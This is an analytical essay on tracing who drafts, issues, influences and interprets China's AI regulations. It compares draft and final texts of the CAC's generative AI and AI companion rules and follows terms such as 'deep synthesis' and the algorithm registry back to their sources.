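# Who Writes China's AI Rules: Tracing the Authors of Regulations and Official Commentary

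## China's AI rules and what it means to author one

China regulates artificial intelligence through separate rules rather than a single AI law. Since 2021 its agencies have issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and voices, chatbots and, in 2026, AI companions. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has led most of this work. Providers must complete an official filing for generative AI services that are open to the public and could sway opinion or mobilise people. They had done so for 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026).

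The people who wrote the rules are much harder to identify than the agencies that published them. The CAC's *Provisions on Algorithmic Recommendation* (2021), the first of the series, begin with a short order. It records that the CAC adopted the text at an internal meeting on 16 November 2021 and that the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator agreed to it. The heads of all four agencies signed the order, but the document names no official, institute or scholar as its writer. The signatures are weak evidence of who wrote the text because they go with the post. Xiao Yaqing signed as minister of industry and information technology, and eleven months later Jin Zhuanglong signed the CAC's *Provisions on Deep Synthesis* (2022), the rule on synthetic media, in the same capacity.

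### The ranks of documents

A Chinese document's rank settles who may issue it and how firmly it binds.

Laws rank highest. The National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, or its Standing Committee passes them, and the president promulgates them. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that on 6 November 2026 the Standing Committee adopted several laws and Xi Jinping signed the orders promulgating them. None was an AI law. China still had no national AI law in early November, when Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) reported an official promise to speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" one. The NPC's work plans for 2025 and 2026 both include AI legislation, but the state has published no draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers. The complete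 drafts in circulation are expert drafts, written by scholars and without legal force. The only AI provision at this rank is Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law, added by a 2025 amendment. It commits the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethics, risk prevention and safety supervision, but gives companies no detailed duties.

The regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, come next. Legal 500's survey of the framework includes none devoted to AI, but the AI rules rely on general State Council regulations. For example, the 2026 rule on AI companions cites the regulations that protect minors online as part of its legal basis.

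Most of the AI rules that people talk about are departmental rules, which ministries and agencies may issue within their own remits. Under China's Legislation Law, a departmental rule cannot add to the duties of citizens or organisations without a basis in a law or a State Council regulation, which is why Article 1 of each AI rule lists its parent statutes. The CAC's *Interim Measures for Generative AI Services* (2023), the rule on chatbots and image generators, rest on the laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. When a subject falls within more than one agency's remit, the Legislation Law says the agencies must either ask the State Council for a regulation or issue a rule jointly. A co-issuer, meaning an agency that signs alongside the leading one, may therefore have signed only because the rule falls partly within its remit.

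Policy documents are a looser category of plans, opinions and outlines issued by Party bodies, the State Council and ministries. They set goals and assign tasks to officials, and companies normally face no penalty under them. The best-known example is the State Council's 2017 plan for AI development. Another is a set of opinions from nine agencies, which Tai and Creemers (2021) translated as *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms*. These documents deserve more attention than their legal weight suggests, because binding rules can follow from them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment identifies a Party outline of December 2020 as the first Party policy document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The first binding rule came a year later, as Sheehan (2023) explains in *China's AI Regulations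 and How They Get Made*.

The Standardisation Administration of China issues national standards, but technical committees write them. A code beginning GB marks a mandatory standard, such as GB 45438-2025 on labelling AI-generated content, while GB/T marks a recommended one, such as GB/T 45654-2025 on basic security for generative AI services. Regulators and companies widely use even recommended standards to judge whether a service complies with the binding rules.

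Non-binding frameworks and guides are at the bottom. The main one is the AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which released the third version on 14 September 2026. Legal 500 says the earlier versions influenced later rules and standards, so a framework can be an early sign of what binding rules will contain.

### The bodies involved

Many of the bodies named in these documents belong to the Party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government together. The clearest case is the CAC, whose website footer gives two names for the same organisation, one as the office of a Party commission on cybersecurity and one as a state internet office. Its original job was to control online content.

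The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry, oversees telecommunications and works on standards. The Ministry of Science and Technology handles research policy. It was prominent early on, when an expert committee connected to it issued AI ethics principles in 2019 and 2021, but it signed neither the algorithm rule nor the deep synthesis rule. The Ministry of Public Security, the police ministry, is concerned with fraud, cybercrime and criminal uses of deepfakes.

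The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy and supports AI infrastructure. One of its officials, Wang Ruomeng, made the November promise about the AI law. The Ministry of Commerce runs trade policy and export controls, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs runs diplomacy. Neither ministry signed any of the CAC's four AI orders in the table below. They matter more in talks with other countries. In October 2026, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in a meeting that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to manage AI together, according to a Caixin headline.

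The State Council and the NPC sit above the ministries. The State Council can issue regulations and prepares bills for the legislature. The NPC's Standing Committee also approves treaties, and at the November session it ratified the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Sheehan found that neither body took part in the first AI rules, but a national AI law would have to pass through both.

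### The main rules since 2021

The issuers of the four numbered orders below are taken from the text of the orders. For Order 21, the last one, that text is City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *Interim Measures for Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2026). SAMR is the market regulator, and NRTA is the broadcasting regulator.

| Issued | Rule | Issuers | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 Dec 2021 | Algorithmic recommendation (Order 9) | CAC, MIIT, Public Security, SAMR | 1 Mar 2022 |
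| 25 Nov 2022 | Deep synthesis (Order 12) | CAC, MIIT, Public Security | 10 Jan 2023 |
| 10 Jul 2023 | Generative AI services (Order 15) | CAC, NDRC, Education, Science and Technology, MIIT, Public Security, NRTA | 15 Aug 2023 |
| Mar 2025 | Labelling of AI-generated content | CAC, MIIT, Public Security, NRTA | 1 Sep 2025 |
| 20 Mar 2026 | AI ethics review (trial) | MIIT and nine other agencies | On release |
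| 10 Apr 2026 | AI companions (Order 21) | CAC, NDRC, MIIT, Public Security, SAMR | 15 Jul 2026 |

Two rows have no order number because the agencies issued the labelling and ethics measures as notices. A notice ranks below a departmental rule in the strict sense, but organisations within its scope still have to comply. Sources also disagree about the date of the ethics measures. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives 20 March, the Chinese firm Han Kun (2026) gives 2 April, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* gives 3 April. The agencies most likely dated the document in March and published it in April. In spring 2026, the CAC also published a draft rule on digital virtual humans for comment.

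In 2023 Sheehan doubted that the CAC could keep its lead once regulation moved beyond online content, and expected MIIT to gain influence. The 2026 rows partly support this. MIIT led the ethics measures, which cover laboratories and company research, while the CAC kept the companion rule, which concerns a service's output to its users.

The list of issuers also tends to grow late in the process. An English translation of the final algorithm rule, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), includes Graham Webster's summary of changes from the draft. The first change he lists is "More bureaucracies at the table." The draft had put the CAC alone in charge of administering the rule. The generative AI rule went from one agency in the April 2023 draft to seven in July. In Sheehan's account, the CAC writes the draft, often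 with help from experts at institutes under other ministries, and adds co-signatories when the text becomes final to win their support and their help with enforcement. If that is right, the seven names on the generative AI rule are poor evidence that seven agencies helped draft it.

### Four roles

"Author" is too blunt a word for all this. Four roles are worth keeping apart.

- **Issuing** a text means publishing it under one's own authority and answering for it.
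- **Drafting** means writing the words.
- **Influencing** means changing what the drafters write without holding the pen, as a company does when it sends in comments or a scholar when an official borrows an idea.
- **Interpreting** means explaining the text to others, usually after publication.

One body often fills several of these roles, but it can also draft a text that it has no power to issue. The State Council issued China's basic measures on internet information services in 2000, and only it can replace them. Yet the CAC drafted the current revision together with MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, according to the CAC's *Notice on a Second Consultation on the Internet Information Services Measures* (2026).

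The rule on AI companions shows all four roles. Five agencies issued the rule, which covers services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user.

The institution that drafted the rules on anthropomorphic AI is also on record. In December 2025 the CAC's *Notice on the Draft Measures for Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services* (2025) stated that the CAC had drafted the text, and mentioned no partner. The omission is probably meaningful, because the CAC names two ministries as fellow drafters of the internet services revision. The notice asked the public to mail comments to the CAC's Network Management Technology Bureau. That bureau may be the lead drafter, but a mailing address is far from proof. The individuals who drafted the text are unknown.

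Influence is harder to see. The CAC took comments on the draft until 25 January 2026, and the final rule has a narrower scope. The draft applied to products and services that engage people in "emotional interaction", while the final rule applies to services that offer *sustained* emotional interaction. Makers of ordinary chatbots had an obvious reason to want that extra word, but a reader cannot tell from the two texts whether any of them asked for it or whether the CAC or a co-issuer added it unprompted. Outside evidence sometimes shows where a term came from. Sheehan traces "deep synthesis", now in the title of a binding rule, to the technology company Tencent, which promoted it as a more neutral name for deepfakes.

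The interpreters, by contrast, are easy to find. An article on the CAC's website presented the companion rule as an example of "small, fast, agile" lawmaking, and National Business Daily's *Digital Technology Industry Watch* (2026) repeated that description for business readers. When the rule took effect in July, Guo's *New Rules on Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Take Effect* (2026), in a state-run economic newspaper, quoted two experts. Chen Liang, dean of an AI law school in Chongqing, argued that the rule would push companies away from maximising users' attachment and towards healthier products. Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, called for supporting standards and closer coordination between departments. Han Kun had already given clients its interpretation in April, with emotional manipulation as the central concern.

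These readings are not equally authoritative. The article on the CAC's site at least has the regulator's approval, while a law firm represents only its own view. Chen and Fan fall somewhere in between, because a state newspaper chose to quote them but did not report that they helped draft the rule. Fan's institute works on standards, so it has a stake in the ones Fan wants written next. That is a reason to listen to Fan about what may follow the rule, but it is not evidence that Fan helped write it.

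## How a ministry drafts a rule and the traces it leaves

There are two good descriptions of how a Chinese ministry writes a rule. The State Council's *Regulations on Procedures for the Formulation of Rules (Revised in 2017)* legally bind every ministry, and a rule that breaks them is void. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) reconstructs how the CAC produced its 2021 and 2022 rules, partly from conversations with advisers who had worked on them. The two mostly agree. The State Council's text also mentions several documents that would identify a rule's drafters, but hardly any of these are made public.

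### From first draft to signature

In Sheehan's account, a CAC rule goes through roughly these steps:

1. One of the CAC's bureaus, of which there are over a dozen, writes a first draft with help from outside experts.
2. The other bureaus comment on it.
3. Other ministries and agencies comment on it.
4. The CAC publishes a draft for comment, often under its own name alone.
5. The ministries and agencies comment on a revised version.
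6. The CAC publishes the final text, sometimes with co-issuers.

Sheehan adds that the order varies from rule to rule, but that the algorithm and deep synthesis rules appear to have followed it.

Outsiders see only the draft for comment and the final text. Other ministries have already commented before the public draft appears, so any changes they secured at that stage look like the CAC's own ideas. Comparing the two published versions therefore undercounts their influence, because it reveals only later changes. It also cannot separate the ministries' late requests from those of the companies and citizens who commented in the same months.

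The written procedure starts earlier, with an annual plan. Under Article 12 of the State Council's procedure, each ministry must publish a plan that gives the name, drafting unit and completion date of every rule it intends to make. When a plan does give the drafting unit, it is the most direct public evidence of a lead drafter. But it records only what the ministry intended, because ministries may change the plan and add rules to it during the year.

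When the drafting unit has finished, its head signs the text and sends it for internal review. If several units wrote the text together, all their heads sign. The text goes with an explanation of the main measures, other bodies' objections, a summary of the comments received, research reports, and relevant legislation from China and abroad. This file is the best evidence of authorship and would settle most arguments about it, but it stays inside the ministry, and the procedure does not require its publication. The ministry must publish the draft for comment with an explanation, normally for at least 30 days. The CAC's notice on the companion draft allowed 30 days, counting both the first and the last, but contained only the articles and no explanation.

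The ministry's legal office then reviews the text, which Sheehan's sequence does not list as a separate step. It checks the draft against higher-ranking law, sends it to agencies, organisations and experts again, and tries to settle disagreements between departments. The ministry's leaders take up any it cannot settle. The legal office revises every rule itself after consulting the drafting unit, so some changes that look like policy decisions may be minor legal edits.

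Finally, the ministry's leaders approve the rule at a meeting, the legal office makes any changes they asked for, and the head of the ministry signs it. The published orders give the dates of the meeting and the signature. The gap between them was 45 days for the algorithm rule, 22 for the deep synthesis rule (3 to 25 November 2022) and 48 for the generative AI measures (23 May to 10 July 2023). NPC Observer's *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council's Regulation-Making Procedures* attributes a similar gap in the State Council's own regulations to a last round of presumably minor edits. For a joint rule, getting the other agencies' consent may also take up some of the time. Each order records that consent but does not date it.

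Under Article 30, a joint rule carries the order number of the agency that led it. Orders 9, 12, 15 and 21 are numbered as CAC orders, which is good evidence that the CAC led all four rules, however many agencies signed them. The order number doesn't show which part of the CAC did the work.

Party approval leaves even less of a trace. Article 4 of the procedure requires ministries to report rules on major economic and social matters to the Party committee at their own level. Some bodies go further, such as the State Cryptography Administration, whose *Provisions on Rule-Making Procedures* (2021) require a central Party leading group to approve its important rules before publication. The CAC is also a Party body, so it could plausibly have a similar step, but another agency's procedure is not evidence that it does.

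(In May 2026 the State Council revised the procedure for its own regulations, according to Xinhua's *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (2026). That is a separate document from the one for ministries.)

### Outside experts

The CAC has long experience controlling online content, but much less in-house knowledge of AI and the legal details of regulating it. Sheehan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of a meeting at which staff from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, resorted to metaphors to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. The agency therefore consults outside experts through informal conversations, workshops or commissioned reports. A single rule can involve more than a hundred experts from universities, think tanks and companies.

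Most outside experts give ideas or feedback, and a few write parts of the text. Sometimes the regulator sets up a formal expert drafting group (专家起草小组, or 专班 for short), and sometimes it simply asks people it knows. The written procedure allows all of this. For specialised subjects, a ministry may bring experts into the drafting or commission experts, universities, research institutes or social organisations to do it. The legal office may later commission them to assess a disputed provision. A professor who "took part" in a rule could have written it, commented on it or helped to resolve a dispute about it.

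The membership of drafting groups is often secret, which leaves outsiders with two kinds of public trace.

The CAC occasionally announces that it has appointed a group of legal advisers. Because the regulator announces them itself, the appointments are not in doubt. An appointment shows that a scholar has access to the CAC, but it is weak evidence that the scholar worked on any particular rule, because the advisers serve the whole organisation.

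Some scholars also announce their own role. Their accounts can be more specific, because a scholar may name the rule and the drafting stage. But being close to the regulator brings prestige, so scholars have a reason to overstate a small role. If a hundred people were consulted, dozens could truthfully claim to have contributed. Scholars who keep quiet are missing from this evidence, although they may have done more of the writing.

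A statement about a particular clause is stronger evidence than a general claim to have advised. Advisers on the algorithm rule told Sheehan that its protections for delivery workers came from the outcry over a magazine article. Their testimony is fairly convincing because they were involved, were explaining one identifiable provision, and gave the credit to somebody else.

### Which bureau held the pen

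The final text of a CAC rule does not name the bureau that led the drafting, so Sheehan infers it from which bureau receives comments on the draft. On that basis, the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law (网络法治局) appears to have drafted both the algorithm rule and the deep synthesis rule. The April 2023 notice on generative AI listed the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau (网络安全协调局) as the recipient for letters, so that bureau appears to have drafted the generative AI measures.

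The reasoning is sensible, because whoever revises a text needs to read the comments on it. The bureau also affects who gives advice before the drafting starts, since each bureau chief has a network of experts, and some chiefs prefer lawyers while others prefer engineers. If Sheehan is right, the CAC gave generative AI to a different group of officials from the one that wrote its first two AI rules, and the new group probably drew on partly different advisers.

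The inference is weaker for the 2021 and 2022 rules than for the 2023 one. Under the written procedure, a ministry can ask its legal office to draft a rule, but that office also reviews rules that other bureaus have drafted and may publish those for comment itself. The Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law looks like the CAC's legal office, so letters addressed to it could mean that it wrote the rule or only that it ran the consultation. The Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau has no such general reviewing job, so the simplest reason for it to collect comments is that it was in charge of the text.

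The same argument applies to the companion rule, for which comments went to the Network Management Technology Bureau. The email address in that notice is named after the subject of the rule, so the postal address is the only clue to which bureau led the drafting. It is a fairly good clue, but it would not reveal a second bureau that shared the work, and a ministry could also direct comments to the bureau that will enforce the rule. The addresses suggest that three different bureaus within the CAC led the drafting of its four numbered AI rules.

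### What a new co-issuer shows

The most tempting clue to who wrote a provision is an agency that signs the final text but not the draft. The standard example is the algorithm rule's clause barring companies from using algorithms for monopolistic practices or unfair competition. Sheehan reports that the clause was added after the August 2021 draft and credits it to the market regulator, SAMR.

Several facts suggest that the clause came from SAMR, China's main antitrust authority. SAMR became a co-issuer between the draft and the final text, in the same months as the clause appeared. In 2020–2022 it was running a campaign against the large platform companies. The CAC's central concern was online content, and the other new co-issuers, MIIT and the police ministry, do not enforce competition law. No other signatory had as clear a reason to want the clause.

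Sheehan calls SAMR the "likely" source of the competition clause, and that seems about right. SAMR had already worked with the CAC. In July 2021, a month before the draft came out, the two had led seven agencies in issuing guidelines on food delivery workers, and SAMR could have asked for the clause then. Sheehan attributes the clause to bargaining, since the CAC needed agencies' signatures at the end and they could ask for something in return. But the CAC might also have written it unprompted to win SAMR over. SAMR influenced the rule either way, but the evidence doesn't show that it drafted the words.

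The claim that the competition clause was new is also uncertain, because Sheehan's paper contradicts itself about another addition. It lists the article on delivery workers among the additions to the final text, but later places the same protections in the August draft. The competition clause may still be an addition, but anyone who wants to rely on that claim should first check the draft.

A new signature on a finished rule may be a formality, because agencies must issue rules jointly where their remits overlap. Article 9 of the procedure voids a finished rule issued in breach of this duty, but it does not cover drafts, so the CAC can publish a draft alone and then need the other agencies to issue the rule. The new signature is evidence of influence only when a new provision fits that agency much better than any other.

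### The generative AI measures, April and July 2023

The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023, and comments closed on 10 May, according to the law firm Zhong Lun's note on the draft. The CAC's leadership approved the measures 13 days later, which left little time to read the comments, rewrite the text and consult six other agencies. Some of the rewriting probably happened before the comment deadline or after the approval. Only the April and July versions are public, so outsiders can't tell which version the leaders approved in May.

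The largest change is in Article 2. The draft covered anyone who developed or used generative AI products to serve the public in China. The final text covers services offered to the public, and exempts companies, universities, research institutes and others that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Han Kun's lawyers credited this change to public comments. They thought it eased the burden on companies still developing models and reassured those that wanted to use generative AI internally.

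They may well be right, since such companies would have asked for this change, but they named no commenter. Han Kun was also an interested party, because it had published its own suggestions on the draft in April, as its marked-up comparison of the two texts mentions. The ministries of education and of science and technology, which joined as co-issuers, had their own reasons to protect research. With so many plausible sources, the exemption cannot be traced to one.

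The same is true of most of the other concessions:

- Article 4 of the draft required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version asks providers to take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable.
- Article 7 made providers guarantee that their training data was accurate, objective and diverse. They now have to take effective measures to improve it.
- Article 15 gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat prohibited content. Article 14 of the final text keeps the retraining and drops the deadline.
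- Article 6 required a security assessment and an algorithm filing for every public service. Article 17 of the final text limits both to services that could sway opinion or mobilise people.
- Article 20 allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan where no other law set a penalty. Article 21 of the final text has no fines of its own.

In a side-by-side comparison (2023), Cai Peng of Zhong Lun took the final measures as a sign that the state wanted to encourage the industry. This explains the direction of the changes but doesn't identify who argued for them. Every chatbot provider stood to gain, and so did the ministries responsible for economic growth.

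A deletion made for legal reasons can look like a concession to companies. The draft required providers to collect users' real identities, but the final text does not. The legal office may have cut the requirement because the Cybersecurity Law already imposed it on many online services. Under Article 8 of the State Council's procedure, ministries should not repeat what a law already clearly provides.

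A few changes point to particular agencies. The final Article 2 defers to any separate state rules on using generative AI in news publishing, film and television, and the arts, which protects the authority of the regulators in those fields. One of them, the broadcasting regulator NRTA, had just become a co-issuer. No other new clause in the measures matches a new co-issuer as well, and the evidence is about as strong as it is for SAMR in 2021. But the regulators of publishing and film also benefited, and they did not sign.

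Article 16 goes further and names the agencies that will supervise generative AI, including all seven issuers, where the draft had referred only to the CAC and other competent departments. Agencies care a great deal about this sort of sentence and hardly anyone else does, so the co-issuers very probably contributed to it.

The new reference to the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress in Article 1 shows how such matching can go wrong. The draft cited three other laws as its basis, and the final text added this one when the Ministry of Science and Technology joined. That timing does not establish that the ministry was responsible. The CAC evidently does not need the ministry's prompting to cite the law, since it did so in December 2025 in the companion draft, which it published alone.

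### The companion rule, December 2025 and April 2026

The later pair is easier to compare because both versions have 32 articles in nearly the same order. The main differences between the draft and the final text, as given in City-Yuwa's translation, are below. Where an article's number changed, the draft's number comes first.

| Subject | Draft | Final |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope (Art. 2) | AI that imitates a person and interacts emotionally with users | Sustained emotional interaction only; customer service, work, study and research tools are exempt unless they offer it |
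| Aim (Art. 3) | Includes preventing misuse and loss of control | That phrase is gone |
| Suicide and self-harm (Art. 11, 13) | A human takes over the conversation | The provider must intervene, for example by offering help |
| Minors (Art. 12, 14) | Guardian's consent for emotional companionship | No virtual relatives or partners; guardian's consent for other services only under 14 |
| Older users (Art. 13, 15) | No imitation of a user's relatives or other specific people | Ban gone; guidance and risk warnings instead |
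| Training on users' conversations (Art. 15, 16) | Separate consent for all conversation data | Separate consent only where the data is sensitive personal information |
| Serious safety risks (Art. 23, 24) | The provider restricts the service, keeps records and reports to the authorities | The duty to report is gone |
| Penalties (Art. 29, 30) | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension | Adds fines of up to 200,000 yuan |

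AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, concluded that the final rule dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale. The clearest example is the human takeover, which would have required a service with millions of users to have trained staff ready at all hours. Companies had good reason to object, but so would any official who doubted that the duty could be enforced have had. The looser rule on training data fits the same pattern and is worth more to companies. No company submission links either change to a particular commenter.

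Parental consent rules became looser for some teenagers, although the newsletter also counted consent for under-14s among the provisions that became stricter. The draft required a guardian's consent before any minor could use an emotional companionship service. Under the final rule, a 15-year-old may not have a virtual girlfriend or boyfriend but may use other companion services without a parent's permission. The age threshold of 14 is weak evidence of who wrote the provision, because China's Personal Information Protection Law already requires parental consent below that age.

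The outright ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors makes the rule stricter and is perhaps its most important change. Comparing signatures does not help explain it, because none of the four agencies that joined the CAC has children as its main responsibility. The idea could have come from any of them, from parents, from scholars or from the CAC itself.

The co-issuers left clearer traces in the provisions about their own roles. Article 4 of the draft referred only to "relevant departments". The final version lists the four co-issuers by field and adds the press and publication authority, which did not sign. It also divides up their powers. Article 29 names the CAC, the NDRC, MIIT and the police among the agencies that can summon a company's executives over a serious risk. For penalties that no higher law provides, Article 30 names only the CAC, MIIT and the police. SAMR signed the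 rule but appears in neither list, although both are open-ended. A new sentence in Article 22 has provincial CAC offices share companies' safety assessments with other departments. These provisions look like the result of negotiation between agencies. They are good evidence of who will enforce the rule and what the agencies discussed, but that evidence does not extend to the rules on suicide or children.

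A stranger addition in Article 6 commits the state to support innovation in algorithms, frameworks and chips, and to pursue research on electronic signatures and authentication. The CAC could have copied the first part from the 2023 generative AI measures, which contain similar language. Electronic signatures are an odd subject for a rule on AI companions. MIIT licenses the companies that certify them and became a co-issuer after the draft, so it may have proposed that part. This is only a guess based on the two texts, though checking what MIIT was proposing elsewhere in early 2026 might strengthen the case.

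In 2023 the CAC proposed fines for generative AI, but the final text left them out. For companion services, the draft had no fines and the final text added them. More signatures on a rule therefore do not reliably make it softer. It is not known who decided to add the fines, and the amounts do not help identify them, because Article 30 uses the exact limits in a 2021 State Council notice. The notice caps fines in departmental rules at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 where a violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm.

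## Tracing a provision back to its source

Comparing a draft with the final text shows only what changed between them, and most of a rule usually exists by the time the draft comes out. It can't show why the CAC regulated recommendation algorithms first, or why it gave its second AI rule a title hardly anyone outside China had heard before. For questions like these, Matt Sheehan starts from the finished rule and works backwards, an approach Sheehan calls "reverse engineering".

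### Working backwards from the finished rule

The method has roughly four steps:

1. Split the rule into its terms, concepts and requirements.
2. Find out when each of them first appeared in public.
3. Follow it from there through the press, research, company reports and ministries to the draft.
4. Ask people who took part in the drafting whether that is what happened.

The last step is the hardest because it depends on knowing the right people. Sheehan has participants' accounts for only some provisions.

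The title of the algorithm rule shows how the earlier steps work. "Algorithmic recommendation" (算法推荐) is an unusual enough phrase to search for. Sheehan found it in state media from 2014 onwards, at first only in occasional articles about business or technology. Mentions increased in late 2016, and several of the new articles attacked Toutiao, ByteDance's news app. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had just told a business magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values. *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, replied in an editorial that algorithms made editors-in-chief more necessary than ever. Its website ran three articles against recommendation algorithms on consecutive days in September 2017, and in April 2018 the CAC made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

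The phrase therefore traces back to a Party worry about who decides what people read. This conclusion is convincing because the editorials, the punishments and much of the final rule all deal with that worry. It also doesn't depend on the exact date of the first article. That date has changed: in 2023 Sheehan wrote that the term first emerged during the 2017 campaign against ByteDance, but a year later he had examples from 2014. A "first appearance" is only the earliest one found in the places searched, and a search of state media can miss a term that engineers or scholars have used for years.

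Sheehan sorts the findings into a funnel of four layers. The top layer is real-world events and conditions, such as a popular new app or a weak economy, which give officials a problem to solve. The second is Xi Jinping's worldview and Party ideology, which affect whether officials see the event as a problem and which answers they can consider. In the third, which Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", scholars, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue about solutions. In the fourth, the Party and state bureaucracies turn some of those ideas into a rule.

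Real rules don't pass through the layers in order. Sheehan describes ideas bouncing back and forth between them, and the importance of each layer varies with the subject. The model is loose enough to fit almost any history, so it works better as a list of places to search than as an explanation of why one idea prevailed over another. That explanation has to come from the evidence for each provision, which varies a lot in quality.

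### "Deep synthesis"

Until 2020 Chinese officials and journalists called AI-generated faces and voices deepfakes (深度伪造, literally "deep forgery"). In February 2019 a clip that swapped one actress's face for another's went viral, and that August the face-swapping app Zao became the most downloaded app in Apple's Chinese store within days. In November the CAC and two other agencies issued rules covering deepfakes. At a press briefing the CAC warned that the technology could "endanger national security", according to Firstpost's *China announces new rules for online video and audio content*.

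This was awkward for Tencent, which owns streaming platforms, a film studio and successful online games, and could use AI-generated content in all of them. In a May 2020 report, its in-house think tank, Tencent Research Institute, argued that it was "amateur and unscientific" to call all such content deepfakes. The institute proposed "deep synthesis" (深度合成) as a more neutral name and urged governments not to rush into regulation.

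The company kept promoting the idea. In July, Tencent Research Institute published *“AI深度合成”首次纳入民法典* (2020), whose title means "AI deep synthesis" enters the Civil Code for the first time. The friendlier label was Tencent's, since the code itself bans *forging* a person's likeness with information technology. MIT Technology Review's *The owner of WeChat thinks deepfakes could actually be good* reports that Tencent, in another white paper, called deepfake technology "highly creative and groundbreaking" and asked regulators to "be prudent".

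The first appearance of the term "deep synthesis" is strong evidence of where the CAC got it. Sheehan found no use of the term in state media before Tencent's report. The Party's Central Committee was still writing "deepfakes" in December 2020, but the CAC used "deep synthesis" in the title of its January 2022 draft, *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (translated by Creemers, 2022). The phrase is odd enough that CAC officials are unlikely to have come up with it independently.

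How the term got into the draft is unknown. Sheehan calls this "a mystery" and suggests that Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or that it may have spread through policy writing until officials picked it up. An industry alliance committee that had been collecting information about deepfakes from companies since January 2020 could have been another channel. The route matters for judging how much power Tencent has, because a lobbyist who persuades an official to change a word influences the rule deliberately, while a think tank whose word catches on may influence drafters who don't know where it came from.

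The CAC adopted Tencent's term but not the restraint Tencent wanted, and the final rule requires labels, security assessments and filings with the government. Sheehan suggests that Tencent's report may even have backfired. To show how useful the technology was, Tencent described many uses besides face-swapping, and the CAC's rule covers a similarly wide range, including AI-generated text.

But the CAC did not need Tencent's help to write broad rules. Its November 2019 rules already covered content made with deep learning, virtual reality and other new technologies, according to TechNode's *China targets deepfake content with new regulation* (2019). Those rules applied to audio and video, so Tencent might still have contributed to the extension to text and still images. There is good evidence that Tencent supplied the name, but very little evidence that it changed anyone's obligations.

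### Protection for delivery workers

Under Article 20 of the algorithm rule, platforms that dispatch workers must protect those workers' pay and rest, and must improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay and working hours. None of the four agencies that signed the rule is mainly responsible for labour, so the list of co-issuers doesn't help explain this provision.

Sheehan traces the provision to "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", a long investigation that the magazine *Renwu* published in September 2020. Meituan and Ele.me together had 98 percent of the food delivery market. Their algorithms set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights and rode against traffic, and some died. The investigation went viral. The companies offered small concessions, such as an option for customers to wait five more minutes, and state media joined in the criticism.

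The State Council responded the following summer, calling on delivery platforms on 7 July 2021 to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay. Later that month, seven agencies issued joint guidelines telling platforms to replace "the strictest algorithm" with a "moderate" one. The CAC published its draft algorithm rule on 27 August and took comments until 26 September, according to *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), a translation by Stanford's DigiChina project.

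These dates are consistent with the magazine article having led to the clause, but they don't prove that it did. Strikes by delivery workers had been increasing for years. In January 2021 a driver for Ele.me set himself on fire over unpaid wages. Xi's "common prosperity" campaign to reduce inequality was also encouraging agencies to act against the big platforms. Any of these could have produced a similar clause in the same summer.

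This case differs from Tencent's because advisers credited the article and the outcry. Their testimony is much better evidence than timing because it identifies one cause among several plausible ones. But the advisers are anonymous and Sheehan does not say how many there were, so a reader can't tell whether they reached this view independently.

Their testimony also covers only part of the provision's history. Advisers to the CAC could know why its drafters took up the subject, but not necessarily why the State Council had done so seven weeks earlier. In Sheehan's summaries, the wording of Article 20 is also closest to the State Council's statement. Most likely, the journalists' article caused the outcry, which led the State Council to act, and the CAC then wrote its clause with both the outcry and the statement in mind. If so, the journalists still deserve the credit, but the State Council,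 which ranks above the CAC, had endorsed the idea before it reached a draft.

One could trace the regulation back further. *Renwu* drew on Chinese sociologists such as Sun Ping, who had spent years surveying delivery workers. They in turn cited American scholars such as Nick Seaver, who developed the concept of "algorithms as culture". In some sense Seaver influenced a Chinese regulation, but saying so doesn't help anyone understand it. It is sensible to stop at the influences the advisers themselves credited, which were the article and the outcry. Sheehan does not report that any of them mentioned Seaver.

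### The algorithm registry

The algorithm registry (算法备案系统) has been the most consequential of the three provisions. Under the 2021 rule, providers whose algorithms can sway opinion or mobilise people must file information about them within ten working days of starting a service. After chatbots arrived in 2023, regulators began to use the registry more like a licensing system, accepting a filing only once they were satisfied that the model was safe.

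The earliest public call Sheehan found for such a registry came in 2016 from Liu Deliang, a legal scholar. A student had died after undergoing a bogus medical treatment advertised on the search engine Baidu. At a forum about the scandal, Liu argued that without a registry, neither regulators nor the public could know whether Baidu had tampered with its results for money. In a 2019 newspaper interview, Liu called for companies to disclose their algorithms publicly.

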